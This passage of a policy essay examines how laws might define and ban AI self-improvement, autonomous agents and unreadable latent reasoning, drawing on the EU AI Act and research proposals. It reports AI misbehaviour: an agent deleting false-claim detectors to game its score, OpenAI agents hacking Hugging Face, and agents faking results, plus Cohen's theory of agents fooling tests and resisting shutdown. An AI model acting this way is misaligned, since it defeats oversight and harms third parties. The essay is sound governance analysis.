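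The main drawback is uncertainty, because a developer may need a lawyer to find out whether its product "infers". Technology-neutral laws also face a democratic objection. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025), which calls the Act's definition technology-neutral and future-proof, cites a 2010 article by the American law professor Paul Ohm against neutral surveillance laws. Ohm argued that legislators have to reconsider a law tied to one technology when that technology changes, while a neutral law extends to new technologies without a vote.

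The Act's definition is also less neutral than its supporters suggest. Poretschkin calls inference a structural criterion, not a purely functional one, because it depends on whether data or human developers shaped the way a system turns inputs into outputs. The definition therefore depends partly on how a system was built. Recital 12 names techniques that enable inference, and they are the first two groups in the old Annex I.

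A ban on a method can follow this approach only in part, because it has to address how a system is made. But it could define the method by an abstract feature, such as an AI system changing the test that scores its own improvements, instead of naming particular algorithms. The Commission's guidelines give some idea of how hard such a feature is to apply.

### What the 2025 guidelines leave out

The European Commission approved the guidelines in draft on February 6, 2025, and formally adopted them on July 29. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They place four kinds of system outside the definition:

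| Excluded | Example from the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Systems that improve mathematical optimization | A learned model that speeds up the simulation of clouds in a weather forecast |
| Basic data processing | A database query for last month's customers |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches moves and scores positions by fixed rules |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average |

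These exclusions don't follow a single principle. The guidelines exclude the weather model, although it uses machine learning, because it only makes an established calculation faster. They exclude the temperature forecast because a basic statistical rule performs just as well. They exclude the chess program even though they list search methods among the AI techniques that enable inference. They also treat use in a "consolidated manner for many years" as one sign of basic data processing. This test is odd because it could also exclude the neural networks that banks have used to read checks since the 1990s.

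Regression is the hardest case to classify. The guidelines list linear and logistic regression among the excluded optimization methods, on the ground that such models have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin points out that this conflicts with Recital 12, which states that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing. The Act can be read to exclude regression, or to cover it because developers fit the model to data.

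The answer matters to banks because the Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. To see where the line might fall, Poretschkin graded systems from level 0 to level 4 by how much the data determine. At level 0, people write every rule. At level 1, the data only set the numbers in a fixed formula. At level 2, the data also determine which of the options laid out by people are used, and at level 3 they determine the structure itself. At level 4, a neural network also learns how to represent the inputs.

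Poretschkin then built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression and sorted borrowers into bands, for example by income. For the first scorecard, an algorithm chose the boundaries of each band and which variables to keep, while for the second, people made those choices after studying tables of statistics. The two performed almost identically, each ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter about 85% of the time. For some variables, the algorithm and the people chose the same bands. But the first scorecard is probably an AI system because it is at level 3, while the second is at level 1 and may not be one.

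This is the best evidence that developers could dispute their category. A bank could try to leave the Act's scope by having an employee copy by hand roughly the bands an algorithm would have chosen. Supervisors could not detect this from the finished scorecard and would need records of how the bank made it. The high-risk duties for credit scoring do not begin until December 2, 2027, so banks have had little reason to dispute their category so far.

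### A regression and an agent under both definitions

Suppose a landlord uses a program that predicts rent from floor area. It fits a line, rent = *a* + *b* × area, choosing *a* and *b* to minimize the squared errors on past rents. The 2021 list would have covered it twice, as a statistical approach and as supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers). Under the final definition it is probably not an AI system, if the guidelines are right about regression. But the program derived *a* and *b* from data, so a court that followed the wording of Recital 12 could disagree.

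Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A scaffold passes each customer's message to a language model, which looks up the order, decides whether to pay and sends the money. The 2021 list would have covered this system because the model is a neural network; the scaffold would have made no difference. The final definition also covers it, because the agent acts without a person approving each step and infers what to do from the message. Any notes it keeps on past cases count toward adaptiveness, which the law doesn't require. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that an agent meets every element of the definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that most agents do, and quotes Commission guidance that treats agents as AI systems.

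So the change of definition probably removed the regression from the law's scope but did not change whether the agent was covered. Neither version distinguishes the refund agent from an ordinary spam filter, which is also a trained model that acts on messages without human approval. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no article of the Act defines an agent or ties a system's risk class to its autonomy. A government that wanted to prohibit agents therefore could not take its definition from this law.

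A list of AI technologies returned to the Act in July 2026, for a minor purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added codes that show which kinds of AI each outside testing organization is competent to assess. The new *Annex XIV* has codes for symbolic AI, several kinds of machine learning, and generative AI, and a last code for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The Commission can amend the codes by delegated act, much as it could have amended the 2021 list.

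### Why a broad list would cost more in a ban

The 2021 list could be broad because it was only the first of two tests. Most of the Act's duties also depend on what a system is used for, and according to the Commission's guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. Under the 2021 draft, a shop that used regression to forecast ice cream sales would have been running an AI system but would have had no duties as a result. If the same list had defined a prohibition, the shop would have had to stop using regression for its forecasts.

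Gaps in a ban on recursive self-improvement would also do more harm than gaps in the 2021 list. If a new technique had fallen outside that list, its developers would have avoided some testing and paperwork until the Commission added it. A similar delay might defeat the ban, because the process it is meant to stop could move quickly.

The Act also gives little guidance on classifying research. It excludes AI systems developed purely for scientific research and development, as *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes, so its drafters never had to categorize methods of AI research. Even the 2026 codes would be hard to reuse in a ban. They include a category for "other emerging AI technologies", which a testing organization can work with, but developers could not know which new methods were legal under a ban with that wording.

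## 1965 to 2025: Proposals to forbid AI from improving itself

The worry about self-improving AI goes back to an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

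Good (1965) did not want to prevent machines from designing better machines. He wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". His argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would stay large, since each one may be harder to find than the one before.

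For decades there was little to regulate. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard the useless ones, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Language models offered a way around this, because they can suggest sensible edits to ordinary code and a developer can test whether the edits work.

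### From strict control to a red line

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an AI conference at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. One of the 23 principles in the resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The principle would subject these systems to "strict safety and control measures", but it doesn't specify any measures or forbid anything. The words "designed to" also narrow its scope a lot. A company that builds a coding assistant and later uses it on the company's own training code can say that it designed the assistant to write software.

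A proposed prohibition followed in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading scientists from China and the West. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The next sentence extends this to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which rules that cover only a system's changes to itself would miss.

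The Beijing rule is partly a capability ban, because a developer could break it by possessing a model that *could* improve itself unaided, even if the developer never let it try. It also works like a method ban, since it allows or forbids the same improvement depending on how it comes about. The signatories would require developers to show, through testing or mathematical proof, that their systems won't break the rule. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says developers should have to demonstrate this to their national authorities.

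The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known call for red lines, asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 but leaves negotiators to decide what the lines should be. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. The campaign mentions self-improvement only in its list of frequently asked questions, where one of several example red lines would prohibit systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organizers say they don't endorse any specific line.

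That example cites the Beijing consensus but adds "significantly", whose meaning is open to dispute, and drops "assistance". Dropping "assistance" matters more. If a person approves a self-improvement loop and then leaves it to run alone, the 2025 wording allows it, while the Beijing wording arguably forbids it because nobody is assisting.

Participants at a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025 discussed more specific proposals, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). These were outright bans on AI systems updating their own weights in real time and on "online learning", in which a model keeps learning while in use. A developer would know whether its system did this, but much ordinary software also learns online, such as spam filters that adjust whenever a user flags a message. Participants also pointed out that AI systems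 already help train and improve other AI systems, so any threshold would look arbitrary.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

In 1959 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that got better by playing, so in a loose sense AI was improving itself before Good wrote his paper. Ren and colleagues class Samuel's program as a learning system rather than a self-improving one, because its learning algorithm stayed fixed. They divide modern self-improving agents into those that update the model's weights and those that change the scaffold. Two other kinds of system matter for a ban, although neither directly changes itself: a search program that finds better algorithms, and a model that helps train its successor.

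SEAL, which researchers at MIT published in 2025, is an example of the first kind. The researchers gave a small language model a passage of text, and the model wrote notes on what followed from it. A program then fine-tuned the model on its own notes. Over several rounds, the researchers rewarded notes that led to better answers. When the model answered questions without seeing the passage, it got 32.7% right before any training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on its own notes. The model tended to forget earlier material as the number of updates grew.

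The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes only an agent's scaffold and keeps the language model inside frozen. It started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picked an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the resulting agent could still edit code, it joined the archive.

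After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, up from 20.0%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents came up with mundane improvements, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, and making several attempts and picking the best. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes and never benefited from them. Its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that self-improvement contributed to the earlier gains.

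A 2026 successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues), got much further. It let an agent compare its failures on different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with an attempt by an agent from another branch of the archive. Changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. With the finished scaffold, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9%. A limit on training compute would not have affected these results, because nobody trained a model.

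AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. It also made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Karpathy's agent ran a similar search in March 2026, but on training code and at a much smaller scale.

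*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says it is plausible that AI is already creating or selecting better training data for the next generation of models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described doing something like this for its R1 model. It had an intermediate version of the model write solutions to problems, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 other examples, and trained its base model on all of them.

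Researchers don't use these categories consistently. Ren and colleagues complain that closely related ideas go by different names, such as self-correction, meta-prompting and self-play. A developer could therefore fall outside a ban on "self-improvement" by using its subfield's normal vocabulary.

### The Beijing rule applied to each kind

Whether these systems comply with the Beijing rule depends mostly on how often a person has to approve something:

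| What improves | Example | If one approval covers the whole run | If every change needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | SEAL | Allowed | Forbidden, as nobody approves each update |
| The scaffold | Darwin Gödel Machine | Allowed | Forbidden, as nobody approves each new agent |
| An algorithm | AlphaEvolve | Allowed | Probably allowed, as engineers decide whether to use each result |
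| The next model | DeepSeek-R1 | Allowed | Allowed if staff approve each training run |

On the looser reading, the rule permits all four, because people decided to start each run and assisted by supplying the computers, tests and starting code. The rule would then forbid only a system that started improving itself without anyone's permission. That is worth forbidding, but it is a small part of what worries people about recursive self-improvement.

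Oddly, the stricter reading forbids SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which were research prototypes, but allows AlphaEvolve and the R1 method, which companies used on some of the strongest models of their time. It allows AlphaEvolve partly because a matrix algorithm is not an AI system. The faster training helps produce a better Gemini, which Google can then put into AlphaEvolve, but a person decides to do that each time.

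### Approving changes without reading them

A stricter rule would also have to specify what counts as approval. The Beijing signatories asked for "explicit" approval, but a person can explicitly approve a change without knowing what it is. For example, an engineer could click "accept" on a hundred changes without opening any of them.

Areas of law differ on whether approval counts when the person giving it didn't know what they were approving. Contract law usually holds people to what they sign even if they haven't read it, while medical law generally requires a doctor to explain the main risks of an operation before a patient's consent counts. The Beijing signatories seem to have wanted something closer to the medical standard, because another of their red lines forbids systems that consistently cause designers or regulators to misunderstand whether the systems might cross the other lines.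 It would make little sense to forbid misleading these people but accept approval from someone who hadn't looked at what they were approving.

A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows what a person reading code changes might catch. The researchers asked the system to stop its agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims. An engineer who approved changes by score would have approved this one first. The researchers caught it because they kept a record of every code change and looked at it.

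How much a person can realistically read varies greatly between the four kinds. Eighty new agents in two weeks is about six a day, which one engineer could review properly. Checking DeepSeek's 600,000 solutions at one a minute would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Nobody can usefully read a weight update like SEAL's, which is a list of small changes to a huge set of numbers. A reviewer could only approve the updated model's test results, and a model may behave differently in a test.

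So a requirement for informed approval would work best for scaffolds, where the changes are in code, and worst for weights. It would also be the first thing companies tried to weaken. Participants at the London meeting expected governments and AI companies to claim that superficial human oversight was enough, on the grounds that they had to beat China. Comprehension audits, which would test whether staff understand the work they approve, are one attempt to prevent this.

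### Recursive criticality

All of these rules assume that the danger lies in a particular system or technique, and that it starts when people step back. A model published in September 2026 casts doubt on both assumptions. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, addresses the gap in Good's argument by asking when one improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep the process going. The answer is a single number, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

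R = χ*a* / σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later AI research. χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small gain grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if R is below 1.

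The formula comes from following a small extra gain in capability, ξ, through time:

dξ/dt = −*v*σ ξ(*t*) + *v*χ*a* ξ(*t* − τ)

The first term shrinks the gain because progress has become harder. The second increases it, after a delay τ, because better AI has made the research more productive. The speed of research, *v*, multiplies both terms, so it has no effect on which is larger. In this simple version of the model, buying more chips or hiring more people makes progress faster without changing R. The speed of progress therefore doesn't prove whether AI is driving its own improvement.

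One of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios shows how a company could cross the line without noticing. At the start, *a* is 3, half of the benefit gets through, and σ is 2, so R is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. Later, *a* is still 3 and σ has risen to 2.5, but 88% of the benefit gets through, so R is about 1.06. R has risen because the company has got better at turning AI's research into finished systems, not because it has adopted a more powerful form of self-improvement. With the scenario's half-year delay, an extra gain would grow by at most about 12% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

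Nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ, so a legislature couldn't use R as a legal threshold today. Burtsev chose values to illustrate different possibilities, and the resulting time from human-level AI to superintelligence ranges from less than six months to 72 years, depending on the strength of the feedback. Burtsev also expects R to fall back below 1 eventually within any one research paradigm, as the remaining improvements get harder to find. Whatever the exact values, if the feedback runs through a whole company's research, a regulator can't tell whether R is above 1 by looking at one technique.

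A ban on a named technique could still help. Forbidding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds would lower *a* by however much such agents contribute, which might be enough to keep R below 1. But the ban might achieve very little if a company could get most of the same benefit from algorithm search and machine-written training data. The Beijing rule has a similar problem, because R can exceed 1 even with people involved at every stage. In the model, human reviewers lower χ, and with it R, only by rejecting AI-generated work. If they approve everything a week late, they lengthen the delay, which slows the growth but does not change R.

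Applying a ban company by company could also fail. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from what the other publishes. Neither would cross the threshold alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Liu and colleagues put the code for their self-improving agent online, as academics normally do, so any company can build on it. A government could try to restrict that kind of sharing, but safety researchers outside the big companies depend on it too.

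## 2024 to 2026: Proposals against autonomous agents and against models with unreadable reasoning

Other proposals would forbid certain kinds of agent, whether or not the agent improves itself. The most prominent, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024), called for governments to stop developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and to tightly control the resources needed to build them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Beijing signatories, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among its five authors.

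### Why an agent might seize its own reward

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal best over a long period. The central example is an agent that a developer trains by reinforcement learning, where the reward is a number that a person or a program supplies. An ideal agent of this type would choose the actions that maximize the expected value of

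r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more distant rewards count and the further ahead the agent plans.

Michael Cohen, the lead author, set out the argument on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024. It makes four assumptions about the agent:

1. It can think of explanations for what it observes at least as well as people can.
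2. It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It doesn't rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the physical process that delivers the reward.
4. It can experiment with that process without paying an extremely high price.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an agent's reward is normally a number in a computer's memory. An agent that understood its own training could work out that every past success ended with a high number being stored there. By writing the number itself, it would get the maximum reward at every step without doing any of its tasks. People who noticed would probably shut it down, and it would lose all its later rewards, so the plan with the highest expected reward includes stopping them. The agent could never reduce the risk of interruption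 to zero, but it could always use more energy and equipment to lower it a little further. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take over human infrastructure if it could, and that human extinction would be a likely side effect.

An invented example shows why the planning horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.8 a day by doing its job. It could instead spend 100 days preparing to seize control of the reward, earning nothing in that time. The attempt has a 90% chance of success, which would give the agent the maximum reward of 1 a day from then on. If it fails, people switch the agent off for good. Over *H* days, without discounting, the job earns 0.8*H* and the attempt earns 0.9(*H* − 100) on average, so the attempt is worth more only if *H* is above 900. An agent that plans a month ahead would keep working, while one that plans ten years ahead would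 try to seize control. If the chance of success were 80% or less, the attempt would never be worth more than the job, however far ahead the agent planned.

The third assumption is the most open to doubt. Cohen accepts that it fits people poorly, since many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences. Training by reward may also produce an agent that pursues something other than reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was usually at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end. An agent like that has no particular reason to seize its reward. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody chose the goal it learned, and avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal.

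### What tests can't show, and what the law would forbid

Cohen and colleagues think that testing a sufficiently capable agent is unlikely to reveal these tendencies. If testers give it a real opportunity to escape, it may escape. If they give it a fake one, it may recognize the fake and behave well because it has to pass the test to get into the real world. Cohen told the podcast that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the trick works, but none would apply to the first agent that saw through it. In the example above, testing has the same problem even without deception. An agent with a 50% chance of success would keep doing its job, but testers could not infer from this what it would do once its chances reached 90%.

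This makes the argument hard for a regulator to use. If good test results don't count in an agent's favor, a developer has no practical way to show that its agent is safe. Cohen accepts this consequence. He would relax the rules once researchers had a theory of how to build such agents safely, and he said in 2024 that they didn't even have a roadmap.

Under Cohen's version of the law, the statute would define long-term planning agents and include proxies for capability. Regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, and estimate the computation and type of training required to produce them. Systems below that level would be legal. Cohen acknowledged that he was unsure where to set it, suggesting a training threshold of 10 to the "20 something" FLOP and then "maybe 10 to the 30 something". The proposal combines a method with a level of capability, much as Schuett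 had recommended for AI rules in general.

The ban would not cover two kinds of system, even if they were very capable. One is a system that only imitates people. Cohen thinks its plans would be about as good as a person's, however much calculation it used to imitate them. The other is an agent with a short horizon. Cohen has designed one that works in a sealed room with a human operator and counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It could understand the outside world but would gain no reward by affecting it. He concedes that this design would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

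The exemption for imitators fits current language models less well than it fit those of 2024. Cohen described the models of that time as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and to complete long tasks. The definition also sets no threshold for "long", so a court would have to decide whether an agent trained on two-day programming jobs qualifies.

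### Scales of autonomy

A lawmaker could instead draw the line at how much an agent does without a person. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a scale with five levels. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers to download. They illustrate each level with a line or so of code, and the refund system from the discussion of the EU's AI Act can illustrate it too:

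| Level | What the model controls | In a refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own answer | Drafts a reply for an employee |
| Router | Which branch of the program runs | Sorts messages into refunds and complaints |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what input | Looks up the right order |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Works on a case until it is closed |
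| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a program for a type of case nobody foresaw |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, fare as autonomy rises. For some, including efficiency and help for disabled users, they found both benefits and risks, but safety, security and privacy got steadily worse. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. They put the line at the fifth level because at the first four, developers decide what code exists and so can, for instance, block an agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that developers did not foresee.

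That judgment is harder to defend now if the table defines full autonomy, because programmers pay agents to write and run code. Karpathy's agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine would both be at the fifth level. But the paper's text has a narrower definition, which covers only systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a sealed test environment (sandbox) would then be legal unless it could get out. Compliance would depend on how secure the sandbox was, and a developer might discover a violation only after the agent escaped.

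Other scales rank agents differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Mitchell's scale puts a coding agent that asks permission before it runs anything at the top level and an unsupervised refund agent at the fourth, while Feng's reverses the two. The scale a legislature copied would therefore determine which of these agents a ban on level five covered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, states that fully autonomous agents "are not yet in operation", which is true only on a stricter definition than the one in Mitchell's table.

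Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They suggest certificates that state the level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. These would be less restrictive than a ban, but they would apply to the finished system, including its scaffold.

### Aguirre's three properties and Bengio's Scientist AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks autonomy is dangerous mainly when combined with generality and intelligence. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) argues against building systems that are high in all three. He calls other systems "Tool AI". Examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but can do only one job, and a chatbot that is general and intelligent but waits for instructions. He argues that Tool AI could provide almost everything people want from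 the more dangerous systems.

The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, says that nobody should build systems with all three properties until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure. Governments would track computing power, cap the amount that AI systems may use, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The proposal doesn't rely on inspectors to recognize the combination. A developer could reduce its legal exposure by leaving out one of the properties, even if no regulator had defined exactly where "highly autonomous" begins.

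Bengio and colleagues propose building a useful AI that isn't an agent. They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the danger Cohen describes. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would do nothing except answer questions.

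It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, with a probability for each. An inference machine would take a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and return the probability of *Y* given *X*. For example, *X* might be a patient's symptoms and recent travel, and *Y* the statement that the patient has malaria. The theories and data determine one correct probability for each pair, and training would push the machine toward it, so in principle the machine could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. More computation should bring the machine closer to the correct probability, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to get safer as it gets larger.

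Predictions can still influence events, as when a forecast about an election changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would deal with this by having the machine predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist. They admit that a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities. The full design was a research plan in 2025. Their shorter-term aim was to adapt an existing model to estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and to block the action if that probability was too high.

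### How a short loop makes an agent

The obvious objection to both proposals is that autonomy is easy to add. Bengio and colleagues raise it themselves, warning that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent with external scaffolding. A simple version, for a shop that wants to sell 100 umbrellas by Friday, might work like this:

1. The program stores the goal and a list of actions it can take: cut the price, buy advertising or email past customers.
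2. For each action, it asks the model how likely the shop is to reach the goal if it takes that action now.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. After a few hours it adds the latest sales to its records and returns to step 2.

On Monday the model might give a price cut a 35% chance of reaching the goal, advertising 52% and email 41%, so the program buys advertising. By Tuesday the shop has sold 30 umbrellas, the estimates have changed, and email has the highest probability. Each time, the program chooses the action *a* that maximizes P(goal | records, *a*). All three pillars are now present: the model provides the intelligence, the list in step 1 provides the ability to act, and step 3 provides the goal-directedness. A programmer could write this program in about 20 lines without changing the model.

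A ban on building agentic models would not cover this program. A ban on agents would, but it would also apply to anyone who can write a loop. The scaffold can also greatly affect performance, as it did in the Mendel Gödel Machine experiments.

Cohen's answer depends on the model inside the loop. If the model only imitates people, the loop should act something like a tireless office worker, and a large number of loops something like a company, which he considers manageable. But he concedes that someone might retrain an imitator toward another objective and unlock abilities that imitation had left unused. His answer also doesn't cover a loop around a Scientist AI, which is supposed to predict the world more accurately than people do, so picking the best of its predictions could produce better plans than any person's.

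The definition in *Science* covers any algorithm designed to make plans and choose among them by their long-term results. Taken as a whole, loop included, the umbrella program is such an algorithm, though it is harmless and has a short horizon. Cohen would also forbid people to *run* dangerous planners, not only to train them. The person who wrote the loop would be responsible, and the difficulty would be finding that person rather than defining the offense.

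Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the Scientist AI to screen the first, estimating how likely each question or answer is to lead to harm and refusing those above a threshold. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could enforce this screening. The screening would do little once the model's weights were public, because users could run the model without the second copy. Bengio and colleagues write that legislation and treaties are needed as well as technical measures.

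*Position* (2025) proposes regulating the length of the action sequences that a system carries out on its own. It argues that training-compute thresholds miss abilities an agent gains while running. A limit on unsupervised steps would apply to the umbrella program whatever model it used. But because the limit would govern operation, it would require records from the businesses that run agents as well as from the few companies that train large models. Aguirre's compute caps avoid that burden by limiting the other two properties, leaving less intelligence for a scaffold to use.

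### Agents in use, and the attack on Hugging Face

These proposals were easier to make before agents became ordinary products. Mitchell and colleagues date the start of serious marketing of agents to late 2024, and noted in early 2025 that technology companies were still holding back agents that could make purchases on their own. By December 2026, the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, listed browsing the internet, writing and running code, working with other agents and speeding up AI research among the things AI systems do. It added that agents may be used in critical national infrastructure and financial services. A general ban on agents would now take away tools that many businesses rely on.

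The strongest recent evidence for some kind of restriction came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems during a test of their hacking ability. Two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to work out how to get past the hacking test.

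The incident partly fits Cohen's argument, because agents that developers had trained to score well went outside their task to do better on a test. But they did not try to secure a permanent stream of reward or take control of anything beyond what seemed useful for the test. The incident also counts somewhat against his claim that tests reveal little, since the misbehavior happened during one. Cohen could reply that his claim concerns agents capable enough to wait for a better opportunity.

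The rules discussed so far would have applied differently to the incident. OpenAI reported that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release, so a rule for products on the market would not have covered it. Mitchell's ban would probably have covered the agents, and a limit on unsupervised steps might have too. Cohen's ban would have covered them only if they counted as "sufficiently capable", the part of the definition he found hardest to make precise.

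*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists other incidents from the same year, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May and a false tip that Anthropic agents submitted to a police department. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR recommended that companies track such incidents and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Legislators in the US Congress responded to the attack with a bill.

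### Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

To investigate or stop an agent, people need to know what it is doing and preferably why. Today they can often read its reasoning. A narrower method ban would keep this possible by forbidding models that reason in a form nobody can read.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes vectors (long lists of numbers) through a fixed series of layers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If asked when a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours and 35 minutes will arrive, it might first write that 9:40 plus two hours is 11:40, then add 35 minutes to get 12:15. It reads each step as it continues. In a model with 100 layers, any calculation that needs more than 100 layers in sequence has to pass through the written text.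 Models therefore tend to have to write out at least part of their reasoning on hard problems.

In the alternative design, known as latent reasoning, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, as many times as needed, and turns only the final answer into text. This appeals to developers because a vector can carry far more information than a token. A choice among 100,000 tokens holds at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for about 65,000, nearly 4,000 times as many. The model also doesn't have to reduce a half-finished idea to one wording. But an overseer who opened the record would find only numbers. Researchers can extract some information from such vectors, but much less easily than they can read a sentence.

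In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They came from rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as from AISI, universities and nonprofits. They argued for preserving the ability to read a model's written reasoning, because overseers can watch it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If a coding agent writes that the easiest way to pass a test is to delete it, a second model monitoring that reasoning can stop the agent before it deletes the test. They said that this method would miss some misbehavior and might not last. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it, but did not call for a ban on latent reasoning.

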